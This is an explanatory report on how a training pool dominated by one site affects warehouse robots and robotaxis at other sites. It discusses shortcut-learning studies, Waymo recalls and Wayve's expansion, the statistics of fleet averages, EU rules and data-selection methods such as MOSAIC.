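Clients can also disagree about what counts as success. One may accept a dented carton that another would send back, so the same pick may be labeled a success for one client and a failure for the other. Unless the image identifies the client or the input includes the client's name, the model faces the same conflict as at the two identical junctions.

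### From boxes to bags

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a supplier trains one model on recordings from two clients. The larger client supplies 95% of the pool and ships rigid boxes, while the smaller one ships clothing in thin plastic bags. Both use arms with suction cups.

In a bin of boxes, straight edges show where each item ends. Bags overlap and crumple, so the model may outline two of them as a single item. It then has to choose where to place the suction cup. The middle of a box's top face is nearly always flat, and aiming there has worked in almost every recording. The middle of a bag may have a fold that lets air in under the cup.

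If the cup does hold, the bag sags and catches on the rim of the bin as the arm rises. A box with the same outline would have cleared the rim. The arm may also lift two bags that are stuck together. Boxes rarely stick together, so a model trained mostly on boxes may count the pair as one item.

Suppose picks succeed 99% of the time at the larger client and 80% of the time at the smaller one. If each client's share of the picks matches its share of the data, the average is still 98%. But at 600 picks an hour, an arm fails every 30 seconds at the smaller client and every ten minutes at the larger one. The arm can try again, so not every failure needs a person, but a second attempt on the same folded bag may well fail for the same reason.

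The margin for such errors is small. In an interview for *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026), Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the picking-robot company Nomagic, said that the economics often collapse if a robot needs human help even once an hour.

### Shortcuts in pooled arm data

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows on a real robot arm how pooling narrow datasets can mislead a model. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a Physical Intelligence model that turns images and written instructions into movements, on two small datasets. In one, the arm always carried out the same instruction and was filmed from viewpoint A, while in the other it carried out a different instruction and was filmed from viewpoint B.

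The researchers then swapped the pairings. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the model tended to carry out the first one, because it had learned to infer the task from the camera angle. Its success rate on swapped pairings was 20%.

Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%. The third object also made the training set larger, but more recordings of the original kind would have left each instruction tied to its viewpoint. In a warehouse fleet, the equivalent of the third object would be a range of products that the arms handle at every client's site.

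The same thing can happen in a very large pool. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, combines datasets from many laboratories. Three models trained on it were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of those datasets. All three instead reached for a can of cola, which is a task found only in a different dataset.

Xing and colleagues also give a formula for how closely a task is tied to its surroundings. For two datasets of equal size with no items or surroundings in common, it is

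normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

A value of 0 would mean that the surroundings give no information about the item, and 1 means that they determine it. C is the total variety within the two datasets, in bits. If each client has one kind of item and one lighting set-up, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has eight equally common items (3 bits) and two equally common lighting set-ups (1 bit), C is 8 and the value falls to a third.

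Despite this reduction, the surroundings still identify the client with certainty and so rule out half the items. Variety within each client's data makes this clue a smaller part of what the model has to learn, but the clue itself weakens only if the clients' data overlap.

The formula assumes that each client supplies half the data, so this problem can arise without any skew. Evening out the clients' shares wouldn't solve it, and signing more clients might not either. In a simulated version of the experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and one model's success rate on unfamiliar pairings fell to zero. Ten clients, each with its own products and camera position, could produce a similar pool.

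### More places or more recordings?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares the value of recording in new places with that of recording more in the same ones. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and setting a computer mouse on its mat, recording up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. The researchers trained models on different parts of this data and tested them in eight other environments.

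Scores kept rising with the number of training environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment. With eight environments, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations, and with 32 it levelled off at about 1,600.

Models trained on 32 environments with 50 demonstrations each succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time on four tasks with new objects in new environments. For pouring water, success rates across the eight test environments had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. With only five trials per environment, chance alone would produce about 16 points, so the results are weak evidence on whether some environments were harder than others.

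Physical Intelligence ran a similar experiment in homes for *π0.5* (2025), training models on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each model was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so adding locations increased the variety but not the amount of data. The robots then put dishes in a sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock homes outside the training set. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

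This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to serve a new site without local data, but it depended on training the models on a broad set of recordings from other kinds of robot before they learned from the homes. Without that earlier training, both the 104-location model and the model trained in the test homes did much worse.

Fleet results from 2026 also suggest this, but less clearly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from a single two-armed robot sometimes made the shared model worse on three difficult tasks, possibly because it had adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Training on the autonomous work of eight robots also lowered success on stool assembly and phone packaging. Larger fleets did better, with success on phone packaging rising from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. But each added robot brought both more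 data and more variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Variety in training doesn't always carry over to a new site. *RoboBenchMart* (2025), a benchmark of robot tasks in shops, includes a test with new items in a new scene, as at a new client. The most reliable model tested, π0.5, failed more than 90% of the time. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that precision is largely a separate problem from breadth. A model that has seen many warehouses may therefore still lack the accuracy to fit an item into a tight carton.

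### What warehouse operators have published

The closest thing to a test in an unfamiliar building is an Amazon study, *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to inspect lifts that carry containers between floors. The models locate the prongs of each lift's forks, and a program raises an alarm if the spacing looks wrong. All 5,866 training images came from a laboratory, and the team then tested the models on 1,089 images from a working warehouse.

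| Model | Detection score in the laboratory | False alarms in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The laboratory scores didn't show these differences, so a test at the dominant site can be useless for choosing a model for other sites. But the two columns measure different things, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much performance a model loses when it moves to another site.

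The warehouse test also can't tell us whether the models would have noticed a bent fork. For every model, the reported accuracy and false-alarm rate add up to exactly 100%, which implies that all the images showed undamaged forks. The images also came from just 20 forks in a single lift.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO did best because its backbone is a Swin Transformer, while the other two models use convolutional networks. A Swin backbone can't be a general remedy, since the driving planner with the huge error in Singapore also had one. At another warehouse, wiring kept the team from mounting the camera at floor level, and they estimated that the changing backgrounds would require more than 100,000 training images.

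*DeepFleet* (2025), also from Amazon, describes four models that predict the movements of the mobile robots carrying shelves and packages. The training data came from warehouses around the world. In a test of predicting one minute of traffic, the best model had an average position error of 8.7 metres and a congestion delay error of 3.4%, while the worst had errors of 25 metres and 187%.

The test data covered "7 days across 7 warehouse floors" that the researchers had kept out of training. This could mean that the floors were new to the models or only that the days were. The researchers report no comparison between familiar and unfamiliar floors, and no separate results for each floor.

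The best model describes each robot's surroundings relative to the robot, so it can't learn that a particular spot on a particular floor is usually busy. The worst model receives absolute floor positions. Relative positions should suit a new building better than absolute ones, but the models also differed in size, structure and amount of training data, so comparing their results doesn't test this idea.

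Amazon says DeepFleet will cut its robots' travel time by 10% across a network of more than 300 facilities. That is a company-wide average, so the reduction could vary widely between buildings.

A change of building may matter less than a change in what customers order. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI coding agents rewrote the program that directs robots around one warehouse. On a different layout, the new versions kept 57% to 91% of their improvement, probably because the aisles there were still only one robot wide. When most of the work shifted to outbound deliveries, some versions improved performance by only 3% to 10%, and two made it 6% worse. The agents edited code and didn't train on fleet recordings, so the result is only an analogy, but it suggests that a supplier should check for changes in the order mix even at a familiar site.

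Published results for picking arms are mostly overall figures. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 20% fewer failed picks across more than two million attempts at Amazon. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), also from Amazon, tests its method on loose items, more heavily hidden items and packages. These tests are useful for seeing how the method handles a change of goods, but they don't cover a change of customer.

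The German company Sereact supplies warehouses with robots for picking, packing and returns. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Cortex 2.0* that the objects its robots handle change quickly "across shifts and sites". The company has recorded over 500 million interactions and trained its model on 10 million of them, chosen to cover varied tasks and failures. The paper doesn't give any client's share of either set. Its results come from four benchmark tasks for which the team collected new demonstrations.

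No published study appears to compare a shared picking model's success across customers, or to retrain such a model without its largest customer's data. Some companies could easily make the comparison. Amazon's Robin dataset, for instance, already includes a station code and an outcome for every pick.

### Does a large client help the others?

Robot suppliers have long argued that a large client helps everyone, because it brings so many products. NVIDIA's *Covariant Unveils AI-Powered Warehouse Robots* reports that Pieter Abbeel, a founder of the picking company Covariant, said early on that its robots in Europe and North America were already learning from one another. Its customers included clothing, pharmaceutical and electronics companies. Covariant later claimed to have collected tens of millions of robot movements from dozens of customers, according to Silicon Republic's *Covariant claims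 its AI model will let robots learn like humans*.

Ambi Robotics makes the largest claim, saying its systems have gathered data across businesses that move 90% of American parcels and 95% of the products on sale. These percentages describe the size of the clients' networks, not the fraction of parcels or products that Ambi's robots have handled.

Nomagic (2026) argues for depth before breadth, so it tries to master the hardest cases in one deployment and then carry the skill to the next. It reports tens of millions of picks across millions of products. Zalando alone supplies two million successful picks a month, but Nomagic first deployed its new model for another client, the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. According to Kahn, the company says this roughly halved how often its robots needed help because of their own errors.

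That is the best commercial evidence for the argument, but it is far from proof. Brack.Alltron already used Nomagic's robots, so its own recordings may have been in the pool. Nomagic also aimed the new model at common causes of trouble, and older software still catches the model's mistakes. Nobody can tell how much Zalando's data contributed without a version trained on everything else.

The arm experiments support part of the argument. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, models trained with 32 objects in a single environment scored above 0.9 out of 1 with new objects in that environment. Data from a client with a vast catalogue should therefore prepare a model well for new products at that client's own sites. Adding objects also improved scores in new environments when the training data covered only a few environments, but with 16 environments, three extra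 objects in each made almost no difference.

A supplier with two or three clients may therefore gain a lot from the range of products at its largest one. Once it has many clients, more variety from the largest will probably help the others less. Even then, local recordings may be needed for the last few percentage points of success, and going from 90% to 99% means one-tenth as many failures. Sereact's model reached success rates above 90% with limited task-specific training, and the company reports 99% after continued operation on data from the task itself.

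### How far the comparison with cities goes

The arm experiments suggest that a model trained mostly at one warehouse will do worse at others, and that recordings from new sites will help more than another million picks from that warehouse. They don't show how large the loss would be. Pouring water is very different from suction picking at hundreds of items an hour, and a 90% success rate in a new room is far below the 99.9% that Nomagic's chief executive says warehouses demand.

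More basically, the arm experiments varied the number of places, not the imbalance between them. With equal amounts of data from 32 environments, the effective number of sites is 32. If one client supplies 80% of the pool, that number stays below 1.6 however many others contribute. None of the experiments tested whether small shares from the other clients would be enough to prevent shortcuts or whether the dominant client's data would outweigh them.

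City results can't fill the gap, because the recordings have a different structure. A car in one city sees many streets under much the same traffic rules, while an arm in one warehouse sees many products against much the same background. A driving model can overfit to one city's rules and streets, while a picking model can learn to associate a client's products with the look of its bins. Splitting one client's recordings by product would test the model on new products but leave the background unchanged.

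Unlike robotaxi companies, suppliers can make the sites themselves more alike. Liu and colleagues moved the warehouse camera to imitate the laboratory view and triggered it when a fork reached a similar place in the image. A supplier can likewise fit the same lamps, cameras and bins at every client, if the building allows it, but it can't standardise the clothing.

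## What happened when deployed fleets left their home cities?

A robotaxi's failures in a new city are visible to the public, while a warehouse supplier can keep a bad start at a new client private. Waymo's expansion has therefore left a record of recalls and federal investigations. Wayve, which licenses its driving software to carmakers, has mostly announced successes.

Neither record compares a model trained on a city's recordings with the same model trained without them, both tested on that city's streets. Without that comparison, which would show how much local data matters, outsiders have to infer the cause of each failure. Scarce local data is a more likely cause if the cars handle the same situation well in their home cities. It is less likely if the same problem occurs in the cities that supply most of the data, or if it began with a software update.

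Waymo (2025) says that in each new city it compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local features and refines the model where necessary. The company says the local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". That would make sense if each city filled gaps in the pooled training data, but the company doesn't support the claim with a count of the refinements or a measure of how well the cars drove before them.

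### Snow in Denver

In September 2025, before Waymo expanded north, the Denver Gazette (2025) quoted David Margines, the company's director of product management, telling Boston officials that Waymo had not yet validated driverless operation in falling or lying snow.

The following month, Waymo described how its model distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and how the car adjusts its speed and braking when it detects poor grip. Engineers also simulate events too rare to wait for, such as the previous winter's once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

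Waymo's test cars arrived in Denver in September 2025 but encountered almost no winter weather. Metzger reported in the local paper Westword that it was the city's hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. In Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo said data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet. That could work, but Waymo hasn't published a test of it.

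Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, as Blyn reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, averages less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say at the launch whether the cars would drive in snow.

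Denver does not yet count as a failure or a success. If the cars stay parked whenever it snows, a clean safety record there won't be evidence that snow data collected elsewhere was enough to train them for Denver.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall notice Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The notice doesn't name the city, but the description fits a car in San Antonio that a flood swept into a creek. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that Waymo's service in San Antonio had been paused since late April.

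The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or new limits on operation, with no trip to a workshop. Waymo began with limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood.

On 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo was using those alerts to plan its operations, so its new precautions didn't cover flooding that came before an alert. By 25 May it had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

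The suspensions matched the weather. Storms were crossing the South that week, and Waymo paused some services because of forecasts, so the list doesn't show that the cars handled floods worse in these six cities than they would have in California. Skew still seems a plausible explanation, because none of the six is in Phoenix, the Bay Area or Los Angeles, which supply 89% of Waymo's listed miles, and four of them had opened only in February.

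The recall notice also suggests that the cause was not simply a lack of local recordings. The car had detected the water, so the failure lay at least partly in what the software did next. The defect affected two generations of the driving system, in vehicles dating back to March 2022, well before Waymo opened in San Antonio. Waymo left the notice's cause field blank.

In November, several Waymo robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco because they couldn't get through flooded streets, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area ahead of a storm and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

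The San Francisco failures may have been of a different kind. Staying out of deep water is safer than driving into a creek, even if it causes a traffic jam. Still, the cars had trouble with floods in the Bay Area even though it supplies 30% of the listed miles.

Deep water may be rare in the whole pool. Skew could still contribute to that rarity, because a fleet that has driven mostly in Phoenix and California will have recorded less heavy rain than one spread across the South. Nobody outside Waymo can check this without knowing how many recordings of flooded roads each city has contributed. The restrictions will also keep that number low, so Waymo would need simulation or staged tests to get more examples.

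### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). School officials later documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

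Waymo attributed its school bus failures in Austin and Atlanta to a software change, although the two cities together account for only 11% of its listed miles, which makes this look like another failure of under-represented cities. The explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice for Waymo's December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had a feature that made them avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users meant to do. With the new release, the system could classify a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive off.

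Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. The cities were the same before and after it, so scarce local data is unlikely to have caused the first wave of incidents. The data could have contributed if the new prediction method needed more examples of school buses than the old one did, but nothing in the notice suggests this.

Where violations are reported may also depend on who was filming. The National Transportation Safety Board describes an Austin bus with several outside cameras, including some on the stop arms that record passing cars. A district with such cameras will find violations that a district without them misses. To show that the fleet's cars behave worse in Austin, investigators would need violation counts from similarly equipped buses in Phoenix or Los Angeles, and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each city.

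Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was in place. NHTSA has not yet established what caused them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin that had a partly human cause. On the morning of 12 January, a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

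More training data from Austin would not have corrected the worker's answer. It might have helped the model recognise the signals on its own, but in its preliminary account the NTSB doesn't explain why the car needed help, and the investigation is still open.

Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises the federal filing. That suggests improvement, since police and school officials issued 12 citations in seven weeks the previous autumn. But the number of citations also depends on cameras, school holidays and local enforcement.

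### Closed lanes in California

Some of Waymo's most serious recent problems happened in California, the state where it has the most data. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways. ABC News describes three cars that entered an active construction zone on a freeway, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280 in the Bay Area. Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

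Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and filed two recalls on 19 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One recall covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The number of vehicles is 4,488, the entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

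The freeway incidents could stem from a shortage of recordings of closed freeway lanes, since most miles in the pool don't contain a closure and each closure has its own arrangement of cones, trucks and signs. A shortage of Californian recordings can't explain the incidents, because the Bay Area and Los Angeles supply 55% of the listed miles. Waymo had already paused freeway service in May while it worked on construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

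Rare situations seem to explain the failures of Waymo's cars at least as well as unfamiliar cities do, because the cars also had incidents in California, where they were not new. The incidents in San Antonio, Austin and Atlanta alone might suggest that the cars fail mainly in new cities.

### Wayve's 500 hours in America

The clearest before-and-after case comes from Wayve, which had been testing in Britain since 2018 and began in California in October 2024. In March 2025, it announced that 500 hours of American recordings had brought its model close to its British performance. The company said it collected the data over eight weeks and that the result covered both urban and highway driving, according to a statement quoted by The Daily Upside.

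Sources describe the result differently. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* describes the model as "approaching UK performance levels", while a caption credited to Wayve in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* says it reached parity.

If the announcement is right, the British model performed worse in America, and local data closed most of the gap. This is better evidence that missing data was the problem than any of the Waymo incidents provide, but it isn't a controlled test. Wayve's engineers could have improved other parts of the system during the eight weeks. Training a second copy of the model on 500 more hours from London would have shown how much of the gain came from the data being American. Wayve also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the system to carmakers, who would save money if it needed little local data.

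A company with ten cars driving seven hours a day could record 500 hours in just over a week. But that is about five times NAVSIM's training data for all four cities, so it is a lot by the standards of the public experiments. Wayve's result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a planner trained on two hours of driving in Boston failed in Singapore.

### Five hundred cities

Wayve's 90-city tour was the first part of a plan to drive one model in 500 cities by the end of 2025. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company, says Wayve has driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan.

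The investor uses "zero-shot" to mean that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for each city. This is a weaker claim than saying the model drove at unseen sites, because the training pool may already have included recordings from a city. According to the same page, the training data come from more than 70 countries. Only about 13 of the cities on the 90-city tour were unseen sites.

People also supervised the drives, which Wayve reports totalled more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Its written account doesn't give the intervention rate, which is how often the person in the driving seat had to take over. Without that rate, readers can't tell a city where the model drove perfectly from one where the supervisor took over at every other junction.

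Wayve also did little driving in each city. If it divided 10,000 hours evenly among 90 cities, each got about 111. Even a city with no interventions in that time could have a true rate of one every 37 hours, by the method explained below, or one every 925 miles at an average of 25 mph. That could be acceptable for a system with an attentive driver, which is what Wayve was demonstrating, but it would be far too often for a car with nobody at the wheel.

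The tour is therefore good evidence that a model trained on varied data can operate in many places under supervision. It doesn't show whether the model drove as well in the 13 unseen cities as in London. Wayve could answer that by publishing intervention rates for both.

### What a fleet average hides

Companies usually report safety for the fleet as a whole, or for their largest areas. A small site can do much worse without changing such figures noticeably. Suppose a site has a fraction s of the fleet's miles and k times the incident rate r found everywhere else. Then

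fleet rate = (1 − s) × r + s × k × r = r × [1 + s(k − 1)]

If a site has 2% of the fleet's miles and triple the normal rate, the fleet's overall rate rises by only 4%. The site's rate would have to be six times normal to raise the overall rate by 10%.

Chance can easily hide a 4% rise in incidents. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles and the normal rate is one incident per million miles. The expected total is 100 incidents if every site is normal and 104 if the small site has three times the normal rate. But chance alone would typically change the total by about ten from one such period to the next.

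The site's own count is more informative. The site has 2 million miles, so we would expect two incidents at the normal rate and six at triple that rate. At the normal rate, the chance of six or more incidents is only 1.7%, so seeing six is good evidence of a problem if the company was already worried about this site. If the company instead searches 14 similar sites for the worst one, the chance that at least one reaches six through bad luck is about 21%.

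A good record at a small site proves less than it seems to. If incidents happen independently at a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of none in 2 million miles is e^(−2λ). This falls to 5% when

λ = ln(20) / 2 ≈ 1.5 incidents per million miles

So the site can have no incidents at all and still have a true rate of up to 1.5 per million miles, at 95% confidence. That is 50% above the fleet's normal rate in this example. The limit shrinks in proportion to the miles driven:

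| Miles without an incident | Highest rate still plausible, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 250,000 | 12 |
| 2 million | 1.5 |
| 8.6 million | 0.35 |
| 271.3 million | 0.011 |

The third row uses Atlanta's listed Waymo miles, and the last row uses the total for all five listed areas. The first row's mileage is roughly what 50 cars drive in a month, at about 5,000 miles per car. At that rate, a new city that starts with 50 cars would take eight months to reach 2 million miles.

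These limits matter most for the worst outcomes. If a type of crash happens once in 100 million miles across the fleet, driving 2 million miles at one site without one can't rule out a local rate 150 times as high. Ruling out a local rate higher than the fleet's would take about 300 million miles without such a crash, more than Waymo has driven in all its listed areas combined.

Miles can also be the wrong thing to count. A car could drive a million miles in Denver between two snowfalls, or spend the school holidays in Austin without meeting a stopped school bus. For such conditions, the useful rate is failures per encounter. If the cars passed 3 of 300 stopped buses in one city and 3 of 30,000 in another, both cities could have the same three failures per million miles, even though the failure rate per bus was 100 times higher in the first.

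### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most direct rule on whether data suit the place where a system is used. Article 10(4) requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk AI system to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article sets no minimum share of data from any city or country, so a developer could presumably comply by using suitable recordings from somewhere similar.

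The article doesn't bind makers of self-driving cars directly. The Act leaves AI in vehicles to the EU's existing type-approval laws, under which authorities approve a vehicle design before sale. It only obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving this date to August 2028 at the latest.

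TNW explains that under Regulation 2022/1426, an automated vehicle's approval covers its operational design domain, including limits on weather. When the car reaches the edge of that domain, it must bring itself to a safe state. Waymo will have to meet these rules in Munich, where it wants to start a service by late 2027. It would have to define the winter weather its cars can handle, but that definition wouldn't show how much snow was in the training data.

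In the United States, outsiders depend mainly on incident reports. A federal order, SGO 2021-01, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo filed its report five days after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). The public version of these reports gives the city and state of each crash, so anyone can count crashes by city.

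Turning those counts into rates requires the number of miles driven in each city, which the order doesn't require companies to publish. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage for five areas, but not for the newer ones, where scarce training data would matter most. The order also covers only crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything may never appear in the reports. In the school-bus inquiry, NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

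## Does changing the mix of training data help?

A company can change the mix of a lopsided pool without deploying its robots more widely. It can choose more carefully which recordings to add, give scarce recordings more weight in training, or generate artificial ones. Careful selection clearly helps when a team can train on only part of its recordings. It is less clear whether a rebalanced pool works better than the full one, and few studies report how rebalancing affects performance at the site that supplied most of the data.

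### Choosing which city's clips to add

The most relevant driving experiment is in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, MOSAIC, chooses which clips to add to a training set when only a limited number can be added. They tested it on OpenScene, the larger collection from which NAVSIM's scenes come, which they split into 32,539 ten-second clips. They trained a planner called Hydra-MDP on 1,000 random clips and used the rest as the pool to choose from.

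MOSAIC groups the pool by city and ranks each city's clips using the current planner's scores on them. The team then runs small pilots. They added 200 clips from one city, trained briefly and measured the change in EPDMS, then did the same with 400 clips, and repeated this for every city. To each city's results they fitted the curve

gain from n added clips = a (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most that the city can ever add to the score and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. After τ clips, the city has delivered 63% of a. The program then picks clips one at a time, always from the city whose next clip promises the largest gain. That gain is approximately

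(a/τ) × e^(−n/τ)

Suppose city A has a = 4 and τ = 500, while city B has a = 10 and τ = 5,000. The first clip from A is worth 4/500 = 0.008 points and the first from B 10/5,000 = 0.002, so the program starts with A even though B has more to offer in the end. It turns to B when A's next clip is worth only 0.002 points:

0.008 × e^(−n/500) = 0.002, so n = 500 × ln 4 ≈ 690

From then on, it takes about ten clips from B for every one from A. With a budget of 4,000 clips, it selects roughly 990 from A and 3,010 from B, for a predicted gain of 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 for an even split.

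In the real experiment, Boston and Singapore supplied nearly all of the first 500 clips. Pittsburgh then dominated until its clips ran out at around 3,700. Las Vegas clips added the least and their benefit levelled off early, so the program hardly used them until the other cities had little left to add. We would expect this if the first recordings from a scarce site are worth the most, and it fits Wayve's report that 500 hours of American driving closed most of a gap.

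The next table gives the planner's EPDMS after adding different numbers of clips. The planner scored 72.0 before any were added. Coreset is a rival method that picks the clips that differ most from those already chosen.

| Clips added | Random | Coreset | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.84 | 76.26 | 77.38 |
| 1,000 | 75.84 | 80.46 | 81.68 |
| 4,000 | 80.38 | 83.63 | 84.25 |
| 8,000 | 82.32 | 84.49 | 85.02 |

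MOSAIC needed about 720 clips to match the score that random selection reached with 4,000. Its lead over Coreset was much smaller and fell to half a point at the largest budget.

### How much of the gain comes from matching the test?

Las Vegas supplies about a third of NAVSIM's test scenes, far less than its share of the training scenes. If the OpenScene pool is also skewed toward Las Vegas, any method that takes fewer Las Vegas clips brings the training mix closer to the test mix. MOSAIC also appears to have used the same test set for its pilot runs and its final scores. The pilot runs could therefore have shown which cities counted most in the test, information that random selection doesn't use.

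An operator would want a method that matches the training pool to the fleet's work. But when a method does this, comparing it with random selection partly measures the value of knowing the test's city mix. Dimlioglu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to draw random clips in the test's city proportions.

The other baselines give a rough idea of what that control might show. With 4,000 clips, MOSAIC beat random selection by 3.9 points. Chameleon, which sets a share for each city and then draws clips at random within each city, beat random selection by 2.5 points, and Coreset, which ignores city labels, did so by 3.3. So most of the gain didn't require MOSAIC's curves. City labels weren't essential either. On the smaller NAVSIM pool, with 2,400 added clips, grouping clips by automatically written captions scored 90.37, compared with 90.31 for grouping by city. But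 Coreset and the caption groups may also have shifted the city mix, so these results don't show how much that shift contributed.

Ranking the clips matters too. On the NAVSIM pool, ranking without any grouping did about as well as the full method up to 800 clips. The paper is inconsistent about the ranking order, with high-scoring clips first in the method description but low-scoring clips first in the account of the ranking test, so anyone copying the method would have to try both.

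The paper gives no scores by city, so readers can't tell whether performance fell in Las Vegas. All nine parts of the average score rose between the starting model and the one trained with 4,000 added clips, but a three-point drop in Las Vegas would lower the average by only one point, which gains elsewhere could easily offset.

The most important result for a large company may be that 2,400 selected clips did as well as the whole NAVSIM pool of 4,141. The remaining clips were close to useless but did no visible harm to the average. In this test, selection reduced the computation needed for training but did not produce a better model than training on everything. On OpenScene, MOSAIC reached random selection's best score with 57% less computation, even counting the pilot runs, and saved about 1,700 processor-hours.

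### Predicting the best mix

MOSAIC estimates each city's gain separately and adds the gains together. But clips from Boston and Pittsburgh may teach a planner some of the same things, in which case adding the second city helps less than its own curve predicts. With 800 clips added from the NAVSIM pool, the curves predicted a score of 90.6, but the planner scored 89.1. Part of the error may also come from extending each curve well beyond its two pilot runs.

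Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put all the sources into one formula. For a model with N parameters trained on an amount of data D, they predict the loss on a chosen target as

loss = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Each h is the share of training data from one of the k sources, and the constants come from small trial runs. Because the shares appear in the same sum, more data from one source reduces the benefit of adding another. The constants also depend on the target, so the best mix could differ between Denver and Phoenix.

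In this version, the best mix is the same for models of every size. Shukor and colleagues also tried letting A and B depend on the mix, which often reduced the prediction errors. The best mix then changes with model size and the amount of training, so a mix chosen from short pilot runs might be wrong for the final model. Their experiments covered language and image models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the formula still needs to be tested on driving.

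### Making scarce recordings count for more

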